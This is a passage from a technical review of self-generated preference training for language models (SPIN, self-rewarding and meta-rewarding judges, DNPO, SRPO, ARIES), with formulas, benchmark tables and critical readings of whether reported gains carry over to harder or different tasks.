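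A later experiment in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) found much less improvement from running SPIN on a similar model with 20,000 UltraChat examples. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.7% to 59.6% after one round, then fell to 58.6% after three. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 31.8% to 27.6%, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported a large gain.

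### The model's own labels

Yuan and colleagues removed the need for reference answers by having the model judge its own responses. They began with Llama 2 70B and 3,200 human-written examples of good answers. They also prepared 1,630 examples of judging by having an SFT model score responses that people had already ranked, then keeping only the examples where the scores matched the human order. Human judgements therefore shaped the model's judging before it began judging its own responses. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts.

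The judging prompt asks for a short justification and a score out of five. A response earns one point for each of the following:

- being relevant to the question
- addressing a substantial part of it
- answering its basic elements in a useful way
- being clear and well organised, and written as an AI assistant would write it
- being expert, engaging and free of irrelevant material

None of these points explicitly requires the answer to be correct. The prompt's wording also matters a lot. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with an older prompt that described five levels of quality.

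Over two rounds of DPO, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. Its average response also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and the win rates are not corrected for length. The model's agreement with human rankings improved too, mostly because of the human-derived judging examples, which raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training added another 3 points.

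Yuan and colleagues tested their model on tasks unlike the training prompts, and scores stayed flat or fell. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, hardly changed. The researchers expected little improvement on these tests because the training prompts had little to do with them.

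*Self-Rewarding Language Models* is now mainly a starting point for other methods. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a solution, because earlier versions performed poorly on mathematics. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to improve the model's judgments as well as its responses.

Meta-Rewarding gives the same model a third role, as a "meta-judge" of its own judgements. As in the basic loop, the model writes responses (seven per prompt) and scores them, eleven times each. For each prompt, the method picks the response whose scores vary most. The model then compares the written judgements of that response two at a time and chooses the more accurate one. The best and worst judgements form a preference pair, so DPO trains the model to judge as well as to answer. To stop responses from growing longer, the method uses the shortest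 high-scoring response as the chosen one and the longest low-scoring response as the rejected one.

Over four rounds, the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests that the paper describes as far from the training prompts, the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%, but initial training on human-derived judging examples had already raised it to 24.2%. Self-rewarding without the meta-judge reached 28.2% at its best. The confidence intervals are about two points either way, so the meta-judge had no clear benefit on these harder prompts. Arena-Hard is also still a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, and a higher score may partly reflect a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

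Training the judge introduced new biases. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge favoured the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. The experiment trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

A model can also label responses without writing a judgement. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the implicit reward, which can be computed from the model's log-probabilities. The margin for a pair is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, leaving out the factor β. SeRA drops existing pairs with small margins, then has the updated model write new responses and selects pairs with large margins from them. It combines models from different rounds to make the scores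 steadier.

Selecting pairs this way can filter out misleading ones. When Ko and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a small model, on the selected UltraFeedback pairs, its implicit rewards followed GPT-4's scores closely and depended less on response length than with other selection methods. The selection also raised win rates across several models, losses and training datasets, but varying these doesn't test whether a model can handle a new task. On a new task, SeRA would drop a pair with a small margin whether the margin is small because the label is wrong or because the model hasn't yet learned what it could from the pair.

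*Ultra-DPO* keeps all the human-labelled pairs and adds the implicit reward as a second training signal. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and training raises the probability of those with above-average implicit rewards. In tests by He and colleagues, the method had a win rate of 87.8% on the dialogue data, compared with 84.6% for the best of ten other methods. With half the human labels, it beat every other method, even though those were trained on all the labels. But when the penalty on the self-labelled part was too weak, the model drifted quickly and its win rate fell. The researchers caution that self-labelling can't fully make up for human data that are sparse or unrepresentative, as they would be on an unfamiliar task. Their tests used general chat prompts.

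### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why self-rewarding works despite the risk of drift. It models a simpler reward than a written judgement, namely the response's log-probability under the current policy, log π_t(y|x). Each round maximises this reward with a KL penalty for moving away from π_t.

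From the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, the exact solution for one round is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(log π_t(y|x)/β) = π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose β = 1 and a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring these and rescaling them to add up to one gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A second round gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Each round shifts probability towards the answer that was already most likely, whether or not it is correct.

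Fu and colleagues count a round as successful on a prompt if the model becomes confident in its own most likely response, y*. They measure the initial model's uncertainty by κ₀, the average of 1/π₀(y*|x) over prompts. κ₀ is 2 if the most likely response has a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, and 100 if that probability is 0.01. They prove that in the worst case, the failure rate after one round is at least proportional to √(κ₀/n), where n is the number of pairs.

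Their main result covers T rounds with n new pairs in each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which the final model gives y* a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the second most likely one. The proof assumes that both are above zero and that the model is flexible enough to represent the optimal policy. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting point.

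The definition of c weakens this conclusion considerably. Since c is a minimum over all rounds, including the initial model, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. The second term therefore can't be larger than the first, and any number of extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The remaining term can be very large for long responses. If a model's most likely response has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the whole response has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bound then guarantees nothing unless each round uses more than a billion pairs.

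The guarantee covers prompts the model hasn't seen, but only if they come from the same distribution as the training prompts. As with the bound from Liu and colleagues, one could extend it to a different mix of familiar kinds of prompt, but not to kinds that never occur in training. It also concerns the model's confidence in its answer, not the answer's quality. It therefore explains how the loop can settle down, but not why the model of Yuan and colleagues, which scored responses with a judging prompt, wrote better responses.

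### Why the loop can stall

In the bread dough example, the chosen and rejected responses were already close in quality by the second round. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern over four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs from each round, and the gap between chosen and rejected scores shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more alike.

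The DPO gradient shows why this slows training. For one pair, it is

−β · (1 − σ(margin)) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

where the margin is the difference in implicit rewards and ∇ gives the direction in parameter space that increases each log-probability fastest. If the two responses are nearly the same, the changes that make one more likely also make the other more likely, so the two directions almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the term in square brackets is at most a constant times the distance between the two responses' representations, though the constant can differ from pair to pair.

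A small gradient isn't a problem if the model has nothing left to learn. To find out whether it could still improve, Wang and colleagues changed how they built the pairs. Temporal Self-Rewarding makes two changes in each round:

- **Older rejected responses.** The initial SFT model and the current model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all of them. The lowest-scoring response from either model becomes the rejected one, while the chosen one is the current model's best.
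- **Newer chosen responses.** DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If its best response scores higher than the chosen one, it replaces it. The current model then trains on the improved pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

Each round of Wang and colleagues' method trains two models, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The table shows length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0 from each method's best round.

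| Model | SFT | Self-rewarding | Temporal Self-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.73 | 19.92 | 27.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.96 | 35.57 | 38.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.45 | 21.53 | 34.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 | 25.48 | 30.58 |

The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gained 5 to 12 points over ordinary self-rewarding. The smallest model hardly improved with either method. For Llama-3.1-8B, most of the benefit came from the older rejected responses, which on their own raised the win rate to 25.73% over four rounds. A stronger outside judge also improved both methods, so both the similarity of the pairs and the quality of the labels limited performance.

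Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of task that they had not specifically trained it on. On GSM8K, accuracy was 53.0% after SFT, 55.0% after self-rewarding and 56.3% with their method. On HumanEval, a programming test, the scores were 22.0%, 23.8% and 26.2%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the increase from 23.8% to 26.2% is four problems. The gains on science and factual questions were similarly small. These results are more encouraging than the declines that Yuan and colleagues found, but the gains are far smaller than those on chat.

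Yang and colleagues developed DNPO (dynamic noise preference optimisation) to address a different kind of stall. They found that after the first round of SPIN, the model's responses hardly changed between rounds, although they were still far from the reference answers. The chosen and rejected responses were therefore too different, whereas in self-rewarding they were too similar. The two findings are compatible because SPIN takes its chosen responses from outside the model.

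Yang and colleagues argue that the large initial difference in log-probability makes the loss small, so training changes the model little. As stated, this can't be right, because the model equals its reference policy at the start of each round, so the loss starts at 0.69 however much the two log-probabilities differ. A more plausible explanation is that very different responses are easy to separate, so a few training steps produce a large margin and the updates then become small.

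DNPO counters this by adding random noise to the reference policy's outputs for the rejected response. A small trainable layer controls the amount of noise and learns to reduce the margin, while the model learns to increase it. For example, if noise lowers the reference log-probability of the rejected response by 10 and β is 0.1, the margin falls by 1. A pair whose margin was zero then has a margin of −1, so its weight in the gradient rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

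DNPO also drops SPIN's assumption that the reference answer is always better. GPT-4o-mini scores the reference answer and the model's response, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response. In about 30% of cases, it rated the model's response at least as highly as the reference answer. DNPO therefore relies on a stronger model for its preference labels, as well as on reference answers.

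Yang and colleagues trained models with DNPO on UltraChat dialogues, then tested them on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge. Zephyr's average score rose from 58.7% to 61.2%, while with SPIN it ended about where it began. Llama-3.2-3B's average rose from 51.4% to 52.8%, compared with 51.7% with SPIN. Most of these tasks differ from the training dialogues, so the results are some evidence that DNPO improves performance on other kinds of task, but the gains are small.

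In direct comparisons of the Zephyr models' responses, DNPO beat SPIN 57.5% of the time and lost 28.1%. However, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which had also chosen the training labels, and some of the winning responses are doubtful. One prompt gave tasting notes for a wine in a "stylish wooden box" and asked for a description of the box. The SPIN model replied that it didn't have the details, while the DNPO model invented dimensions, a hinged lid and a felt lining. Yang and colleagues present the DNPO model's answer as the better one.

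## Does training a model to revise its answers make it robust?

The methods above change where preference pairs come from. Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO), which Choi and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, keeps a fixed set of labelled pairs but trains the model to improve an existing answer as well as to write one from scratch. Choi and colleagues prove that the ideal result doesn't depend on the source of the responses in the pairs, whereas DPO and IPO can favour a different response when that source changes. They also report that, after training on Reddit posts, SRPO beats DPO by a large margin on news articles. That experiment doesn't directly test the proof, because it changes the prompts rather than the source of the responses.

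### Two policies with opposite goals

SRPO uses two policies. The generator, π(y|x), writes an answer y to a prompt x. The reviser, π†(y′|y, x), receives the prompt and that answer and writes a new version, y′. For the Reddit post about the flatmate who owes rent, the generator might write "flatmate trouble, advice please", and the reviser might turn this into a summary that states the debt and the writer's question. The objective is

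min over π, max over π† of E[ p(y′ ≻ y|x) − β · KL(π† ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

where y comes from the generator and y′ from the reviser. The reviser maximises the probability that people prefer its version to the draft. The generator minimises the same quantity, which it can only do by writing drafts that are hard to improve. Each policy pays a penalty for moving away from its own reference policy. The two penalties have opposite signs because one policy maximises the objective and the other minimises it.

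If the reviser had to write its answer without seeing the draft, SRPO's objective would be the same as that of Nash-MD, an earlier method that looks for a policy no other policy can beat. Nash-MD needs new samples throughout training, but SRPO can train offline on existing pairs because the problem can be solved with a formula when the reviser is given the draft.

Choi and colleagues also give practical reasons for learning to revise. The best possible answer to a prompt is rarely in the dataset, but every pair contains a worse answer and a better one, so it may be easier to learn how to improve an answer than how to write the best one. A model that writes one token at a time can't take back an early mistake, but a second attempt gives it a chance to fix it. SFT on drafts and corrections would need a new kind of dataset, and the model might learn to ignore the draft and predict the correction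 from the prompt alone.

SRPO doesn't entirely avoid that last problem. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the response most likely to be preferred to a draft is the one with the highest reward, whatever the draft. An ideal reviser would therefore favour the same response for every draft. The draft would still affect how strongly the reviser favoured that response and which revisions its reference policy made likely.

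### Deriving the training loss

The derivation starts with the reviser. For a fixed draft y, the reviser's problem is the RLHF objective with p(y′ ≻ y|x) as the reward, so the solution has the familiar form:

π†\*(y′|y, x) = π_ref(y′|y, x) · exp(p(y′ ≻ y|x)/β) / Z(y, x)

Z(y, x) is again the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Here it also measures how easy y is to improve, because it is large when the reference policy's likely revisions often beat y.

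With the ideal reviser in place, the first two terms of the objective reduce to β log Z(y, x). The generator therefore minimises the average of β log Z(y, x) plus its own KL penalty, and the solution is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) / Z(y, x)

The easier a response is to improve, the more the generator lowers its probability relative to the reference policy. Neither formula contains μ.

As in DPO, Z is too expensive to compute, and the remedy is again to subtract it away. Write g(y) for the generator's log-ratio, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and g†(y′|y) for the reviser's. Taking logarithms of the first formula gives p(y′ ≻ y|x) = β g†(y′|y) + β log Z(y, x). The second formula replaces log Z(y, x) with −g(y), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Writing the result once for revising y into y′ and once for revising y′ into y, then subtracting, gives

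p(y′ ≻ y|x) = ½ + (β/2) · [g†(y′|y) + g(y′) − g†(y|y′) − g(y)]

(The general formula in the paper has g(y) and g(y′) the wrong way round, but its training loss has them in the right places.) A second equation involves only the reviser. It compares making a revision with leaving the draft as it is:

p(y′ ≻ y|x) = ½ + β · [g†(y′|y) − g†(y|y)]

Training minimises the squared errors of both equations on the labelled pairs, with a label of 1 or 0 in place of the unknown probability. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, this gives

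L_gen = ( β[g†(y_w|y_l) + g(y_w) − g†(y_l|y_w) − g(y_l)] − 1 )²

L_rev = ( ½ − β[g†(y_w|y_l) − g†(y_l|y_l)] )² + ( ½ − β[g†(y_w|y_w) − g†(y_l|y_w)] )²

L_SRPO = (1 − α) · L_gen + α · L_rev

The first part of L_rev trains the model to replace a rejected answer with the chosen one instead of repeating it, and the second part trains it to keep a chosen answer instead of replacing it with the rejected one. The same language model writes and revises the answers. To revise a summary, it receives the original prompt with the previous summary added as an "example summary". The prompt has no instruction to improve on the example, so the model has to learn that from training.

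The ideal policies satisfy both equations exactly for every pair of responses, so their error is zero no matter how often μ produces each pair. SRPO can fit any preferences, including ones that break the Bradley–Terry assumption, because it has a separate set of scores for each draft, whereas IPO has only one score per response.

As with DPO, the argument assumes full coverage, enough labels and a flexible enough model, so some dependence on μ is likely to remain in practice.

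Choi and colleagues state the theorem for any α from 0 to 1, but the loss determines both policies only when α is strictly between those values. At α = 0, the loss has many solutions. With three possible responses, L_gen gives three equations, while the two policies have eight free probabilities between them. Any generator, even one that nearly always writes the worst response, can satisfy the equations if it is paired with a suitable reviser. At α = 1, the loss doesn't involve a separate generator.

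### The three-response example again

In the earlier example with three responses, y2 beat both others, but DPO and IPO put y0 first when μ mostly produced y1. SRPO's formulas give the following results for that example when β = 1 and the reference policies are uniform.

| Draft | Reviser writes y0 | Reviser writes y1 | Reviser writes y2 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y0 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.56 |
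| y1 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 2.15 |
| y2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.43 |

The response y1 is the easiest to improve and y2 the hardest. The generator's probabilities are proportional to 1/Z, which gives about 0.36 for y0, 0.26 for y1 and 0.39 for y2 when β = 1. The generator favours y2 only slightly because β = 1 is a heavy penalty here. At β = 0.1, the probability of y2 rises to 0.87. These results hold for any μ.

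The generator that Choi and colleagues trained favoured y2 on both datasets, but they set α = 0, so the loss alone doesn't explain this. The starting point and the optimiser's path must have helped select one solution among many.

SRPO's solution still depends on the reference policies. Suppose the generator's reference policy stays uniform, but the reviser's reference policy produces y1 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, as the skewed μ did.

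| Reviser's reference policy | β | y0 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Mostly y1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Mostly y1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

At β = 1, the generator now puts y0 first, with almost the same probabilities as IPO on the skewed data. This happens because, when β is large, log Z(y, x) is close to 1/β times the average chance that a response from the reviser's reference policy beats y. SRPO then behaves like IPO with that reference policy in place of μ. When β is small, Z depends mainly on the strongest reply to each draft, and much less on how often the reference policy produces the weaker replies. SRPO's robustness in this example therefore comes partly from a weak penalty (small β).

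When the SFT model is both μ and the reference policy, replacing it changes both, so a method that depends on the reference policy but not on μ would have limited protection.

The formulas also don't imply that revision helps. At β = 1, passing the generator's answers through the reviser leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. At β = 0.1, one revision lowers the probability of y2 from 87% to 82% and raises that of y1, the worst response, from 1% to 6%. No response beats y2, but the penalty keeps the reviser somewhat close to its uniform reference policy, so it sometimes replaces y2 with something worse. If revision improves a real model's answers, it's probably because the generator is still some way from ideal, or because having a draft makes it easier for a language model to produce a better answer.

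### From Reddit posts to XSum

In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B using SFT on 116,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, followed by preference training on 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tested performance on unfamiliar material with XSum, a set of BBC news articles with very short reference summaries. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the references for 1,024 articles.

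After five revisions, SRPO won about 90% of these comparisons, 15.2 points more than DPO. Its lead over DPO was 10.5 points with no revision, 12.1 after one and 13.0 after two, and it fell to 14.9 after six. About two thirds of the lead after five revisions existed before the model revised anything. On Reddit posts, SRPO did best after four revisions, and its lead over the other methods was smaller. DPO and IPO did not improve on either test when they revised their own summaries.

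Choi and colleagues expected SRPO's lead over DPO to be larger on news than on Reddit posts, because they reasoned that robustness to μ matters less on familiar data. But their test changed the texts but not μ, and the theorem doesn't cover prompts missing from the training data. On XSum articles, SRPO depends as much as DPO does on how the network generalises from Reddit posts.

The wording of Choi and colleagues' paper makes the two kinds of shift easy to confuse. The abstract of the first version, from June 2024, equates a "task-dependent" solution with one that is "not robust to out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks". The introduction to the ICLR version explains the dependence on the training task in terms of μ. By that definition, a new source of summaries for the same Reddit posts would be a new task, but a move to news articles would not necessarily be one.

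A direct test would use the same Reddit posts to collect two sets of preference pairs, for example one with summaries from a weak model and one with summaries from a strong model. If the theorem matters in practice, SRPO models trained on the two sets should resemble each other more than DPO models do. Choi and colleagues ran this kind of test only on the three-response example.

The theorem and the XSum result could still plausibly be linked. A model that learns what beats the particular summaries in a dataset may learn habits that don't suit other texts, and a model trained with SRPO might learn fewer of them. SRPO's bigger lead on news fits this explanation. It would fit equally well if learning to turn a worse summary into a better one teaches a model more about summaries in general, an effect unrelated to μ.

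### How strong were the baselines?

SRPO's 10.5-point lead without revision is the fairest figure for comparing it with DPO, since each model writes one summary. Part of the lead may come from the training settings. Choi and colleagues trained all the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, but they used different values of β and the learning rate. For DPO, they used the values from Rafailov and colleagues, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. For SRPO and IPO, they used β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. β has different effects in different losses, so the settings needn't match, but a search over DPO's settings might have raised its score.

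IPO is a better control in this respect because it also has a squared loss and used the same β and learning rate as SRPO. SRPO beat it on XSum too, though Choi and colleagues describe the margin as clearest against DPO. They chose IPO's settings from a range that worked and observed that its performance hardly varied with the settings.

An experiment varying α suggests that the generator's side of the theory isn't the main source of the gains. Training with L_rev alone almost matched the best results, while L_gen alone did worse. Combining them helped somewhat, mostly on news. L_rev trains the model only to revise answers, not to write ones that are hard to improve, so if it also improves first drafts, it does so through the weights that both roles share.

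The 90% figure is hard to interpret. It measures wins over XSum's reference summaries, which are brief and leave out a lot. For an article about a Welsh council that had cleared personal items from graves, SRPO's first summary said in 20 words that a minister had rejected a petition for legislation. The revised summary took 36 words and added the minister's reason. The longer version may be a real improvement, but GPT-4 may also favour extra detail in itself, and Choi and colleagues didn't correct the XSum win rates for length. They also didn't report how the SFT model did on XSum, so the experiment can't show how much any of the preference methods gained or lost there.

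The paper lists DPO and IPO summaries for the same article that describe a politician's speeding points. Two separately trained models are unlikely to have invented the same unrelated story, so the table probably pairs their summaries with the wrong article. Nothing indicates that the mistake affected the scores, but the example can't be used to compare the methods.

Revision also takes extra computation. With five revisions, the model writes six summaries of each article, all but the first from a longer prompt. A developer could use the same computation to generate six independent summaries with DPO and choose the best with a reward model. Kirk and colleagues found that choosing the best of sixteen summaries beat RLHF on news, so this would be a strong alternative. Choi and colleagues instead had the DPO model revise its summaries, using a prompt format it was not trained on.

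### Harder chat prompts

In a second experiment, reported in the paper's appendix, Choi and colleagues tuned β and the learning rate for every method. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested it on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Meta's own chat version of the model. SRPO's win rate was about 4 points higher than those of DPO and IPO without revision and 6 points higher after one revision, when it reached 56%.

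The table shows how often SRPO won in direct comparisons. RPO, from Liu and colleagues, adds an SFT loss to DPO, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference policy.

| Opponent | Neither model revises | Both models revise once |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.7% | 67.5% |
| IPO | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| RPO | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| SimPO | 63.1% | 74.9% |

With 500 prompts, chance alone could move a win rate near 50% by about 4 points either way, so without revision, SRPO is hard to distinguish from DPO, IPO or RPO in direct comparisons. The 10.5-point lead on XSum was much larger. The tuning may explain some of the difference, but the model, data and task also changed.

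The larger leads in the last column come from comparisons in which the other models also revise their answers, although nobody trained them to. A developer who used DPO would keep the first answer, so they would need a comparison of SRPO's revised answer with DPO's first answer, which the table doesn't include.

On these prompts, SRPO was best after one revision, and the win rates of all the methods dropped substantially with further revisions. On XSum, five revisions had been better than one. Someone with a new kind of task would therefore need a way to judge answers on that task to find out when to stop revising.

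### SRPO in a commercial model

Cohere, where Choi and colleagues developed SRPO, has since used it in a large commercial model. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on that model, says that the team tried SLiC, IPO, DPO and SRPO for instruction-following and that SRPO performed best across the evaluation tasks. The report gives no scores for the comparison, and it isn't an independent replication because it comes from the same company. It does indicate that SRPO works in models much larger than 7 or 8 billion parameters.

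Cohere used SRPO again in a final stage meant to improve the model's style. For general prompts, a reward model scored candidate responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected responses. SRPO can thus train on pairs that a model helped to produce, but the loss doesn't create them. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, every training pair came from an existing dataset. When a model revises its summary of a news article at the time of use, it doesn't create new preference data or learn anything from the article.

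For safety training, the team used IPO instead of SRPO, after finding that IPO and DPO performed similarly and that SLiC gave a worse trade-off between refusing too much and too little.

### Training on the model's own revisions

*ARIES* (Zeng, Cui et al., 2025) uses revision to generate preference data. Its loss keeps SRPO's L_rev almost unchanged but replaces L_gen with the ordinary DPO loss, which gives up the theoretical independence from μ for direct answers. It also adds revision examples to the SFT stage that train the model to write the chosen response when its prompt includes the rejected one.

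ARIES first trains Llama-3.1-8B on 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The model then answers 5,000 new prompts and revises each answer three times. The simplest version of ARIES always marks the third revision as chosen and the first answer as rejected, so no judge looks at the new pairs. Another version uses an outside reward model to pick the best and worst of the four answers. Both versions then repeat the process with 10,000 more prompts.

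The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, win rates on Arena-Hard and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. All figures are percentages, and "revised" means after three revisions.

| Training | AlpacaEval: direct | AlpacaEval: revised | Arena-Hard: direct | Arena-Hard: revised | MATH: direct | MATH: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | 17.9 | 18.3 | 16.5 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 34.6 |
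| Self-rewarding, two rounds | 18.2 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 11.0 | 35.3 | 34.7 |
| DPO with reward model, two rounds | 34.1 | 34.5 | 29.6 | 23.7 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| ARIES on fixed pairs | 19.1 | 28.8 | 17.4 | 23.5 | 38.3 | 42.4 |
| ARIES with fixed rule, two rounds | 28.4 | 41.3 | 24.9 | 32.0 | 39.5 | 43.9 |
| ARIES with reward model, two rounds | 45.0 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 50.3 | 48.7 | 50.1 |

Models trained only to answer got worse on Arena-Hard when they revised. This supports the view that revision has to be learned, and it is another reason to distrust comparisons that use an untrained reviser as the baseline. The paper's headline result, a 27.8-point lead over iterative DPO on AlpacaEval, is such a comparison. The lead is 10.9 points when both models answer directly.

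Learning to revise on the fixed pairs hardly improved the model's direct answers to chat prompts. ARIES scored about 1 point higher than DPO on both chat benchmarks. SRPO's lead on XSum without revision was ten times larger, but the two results don't contradict each other because ARIES lacks L_gen and the tasks are different.

The fixed rule worked surprisingly well for chat, raising the direct AlpacaEval score from 19.1% to 28.4% over two rounds without outside labels on the new pairs. But it depends on earlier outside labels, because the model learned to revise from UltraFeedback's preferences. It also assumes that three revisions improve an answer, which isn't always true. Zeng and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit from revision in the second round to the errors this introduces.

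The same rule did little for mathematics, which differs more from the training prompts. Two rounds raised direct accuracy on MATH from 38.3% to 39.5%. Revised accuracy ended at 43.9%, below the 45.5% the model had reached after SFT, before any preference training. On GSM8K, revised accuracy fell from 72.2% to 71.2% over the two rounds. With the reward model's labels, direct accuracy on MATH rose by 10 points, so the fixed rule's lack of progress seems to come from its labels rather than a limit on what the model could learn.

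Revising at the time of use also became less valuable in mathematics. In the strongest ARIES model, three revisions added 1.4 points on MATH and 1.7 on GSM8K. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model lacked training in the relevant ways of solving problems. Some of the larger gains in weaker models may have occurred because a second attempt often just put the answer in a form that the scoring program could read. The ordinary SFT model improved from 18.2% to 29.5% on MATH when it revised, although it had no training in revision.

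Models trained on pairs built from sequential revisions did better overall than models trained on pairs built from several independent answers to each prompt. A version of the revision loss based on the Bradley–Terry model performed about as well as the one taken from SRPO. These results suggest that practice at revision matters more than the exact loss, and that the property Choi and colleagues proved for SRPO isn't necessary for the benefit.

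### Revision with checkable answers

Later work has mostly moved to mathematics, where reinforcement learning can reward a revision that reaches the right answer. *ScRPO* (2025) reports gains of 5.7 and 4.7 points on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Simply prompting the models to check their work raised the smaller model's average score by 0.4 points and lowered the larger model's AIME score by 1.8 points. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a model that learned from its own written critiques scored 4.5 points higher on average than one trained with GRPO alone.

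*SRPO* (2026) tested an unrelated method with the same initials, Self-Reflective Policy Optimization. Removing the reflection, so that the model just tried again, lowered the AIME 2024 score by 7.5 points. Using a larger model's reflections instead of the model's own lowered it by 1.8 points, which is about half a problem on this test. The method's lead over GRPO was 7.8 points for the smallest model and 3.8 for the largest, so stronger models may have less to gain.

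Choi and colleagues had objected to earlier reinforcement learning of this kind because it rewards only the final answer, which a model can improve while ignoring its draft. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards each revision according to how much it changes performance. The model receives feedback on some problems, then edits the instructions and notes in its own prompt. With this training, a model with 4 billion parameters made better edits than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on database queries and general questions. It could also edit prompts for other models without further training, but the edits still rely on feedback from problems of the kind the model will face.

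## Do gains from self-generated preferences carry over to harder or different tasks?

Most of the gains from self-generated preferences described so far were on prompts much like the training prompts. Models also improve on harder problems of the same kind, though usually by less than they would with correct labels. Gains on different kinds of task are small and inconsistent. In both cases, training seems mainly to make models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

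### From school mathematics to algebra

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) gave an early warning that a model can improve on its training task while getting worse at harder problems. They first trained Mistral-7B with SFT on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model then wrote 50 solutions to each training problem, and they used the known answers as oracle labels to sort these into correct and incorrect solutions.

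They compared three ways of training on these solutions over several rounds. Iterative SFT used the correct solutions, iterative DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and a third method alternated between SFT and DPO. Accuracy on new GSM8K problems rose from 61.8% to 68.9% with SFT, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with the alternating method.

They then tested the same models on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy fell with iterative SFT and with the alternating method, but rose with iterative DPO. To compare easy and hard problems, Wu and colleagues used a measure they call group disparity:

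disparity = (Level 1 accuracy − Level 5 accuracy) / Level 1 accuracy

Disparity grew with all three methods. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO's overall gain came from fitting simpler problems at the expense of harder ones.

Disparity alone doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on Level 1 and from 8% to 9% on Level 5. Disparity grows from 0.80 to 0.82, although the model has improved on the hardest problems too. With iterative DPO, overall accuracy and disparity both rose, so Level 5 accuracy could have risen or fallen. The evidence that iterative SFT hurt performance on the hardest problems is stronger, because disparity grew while overall accuracy fell. If Level 5 accuracy had risen, Level 1 accuracy must have risen by a larger proportion, so overall accuracy could have fallen only if the middle levels got worse. It's much more likely that Level 5 accuracy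 fell.

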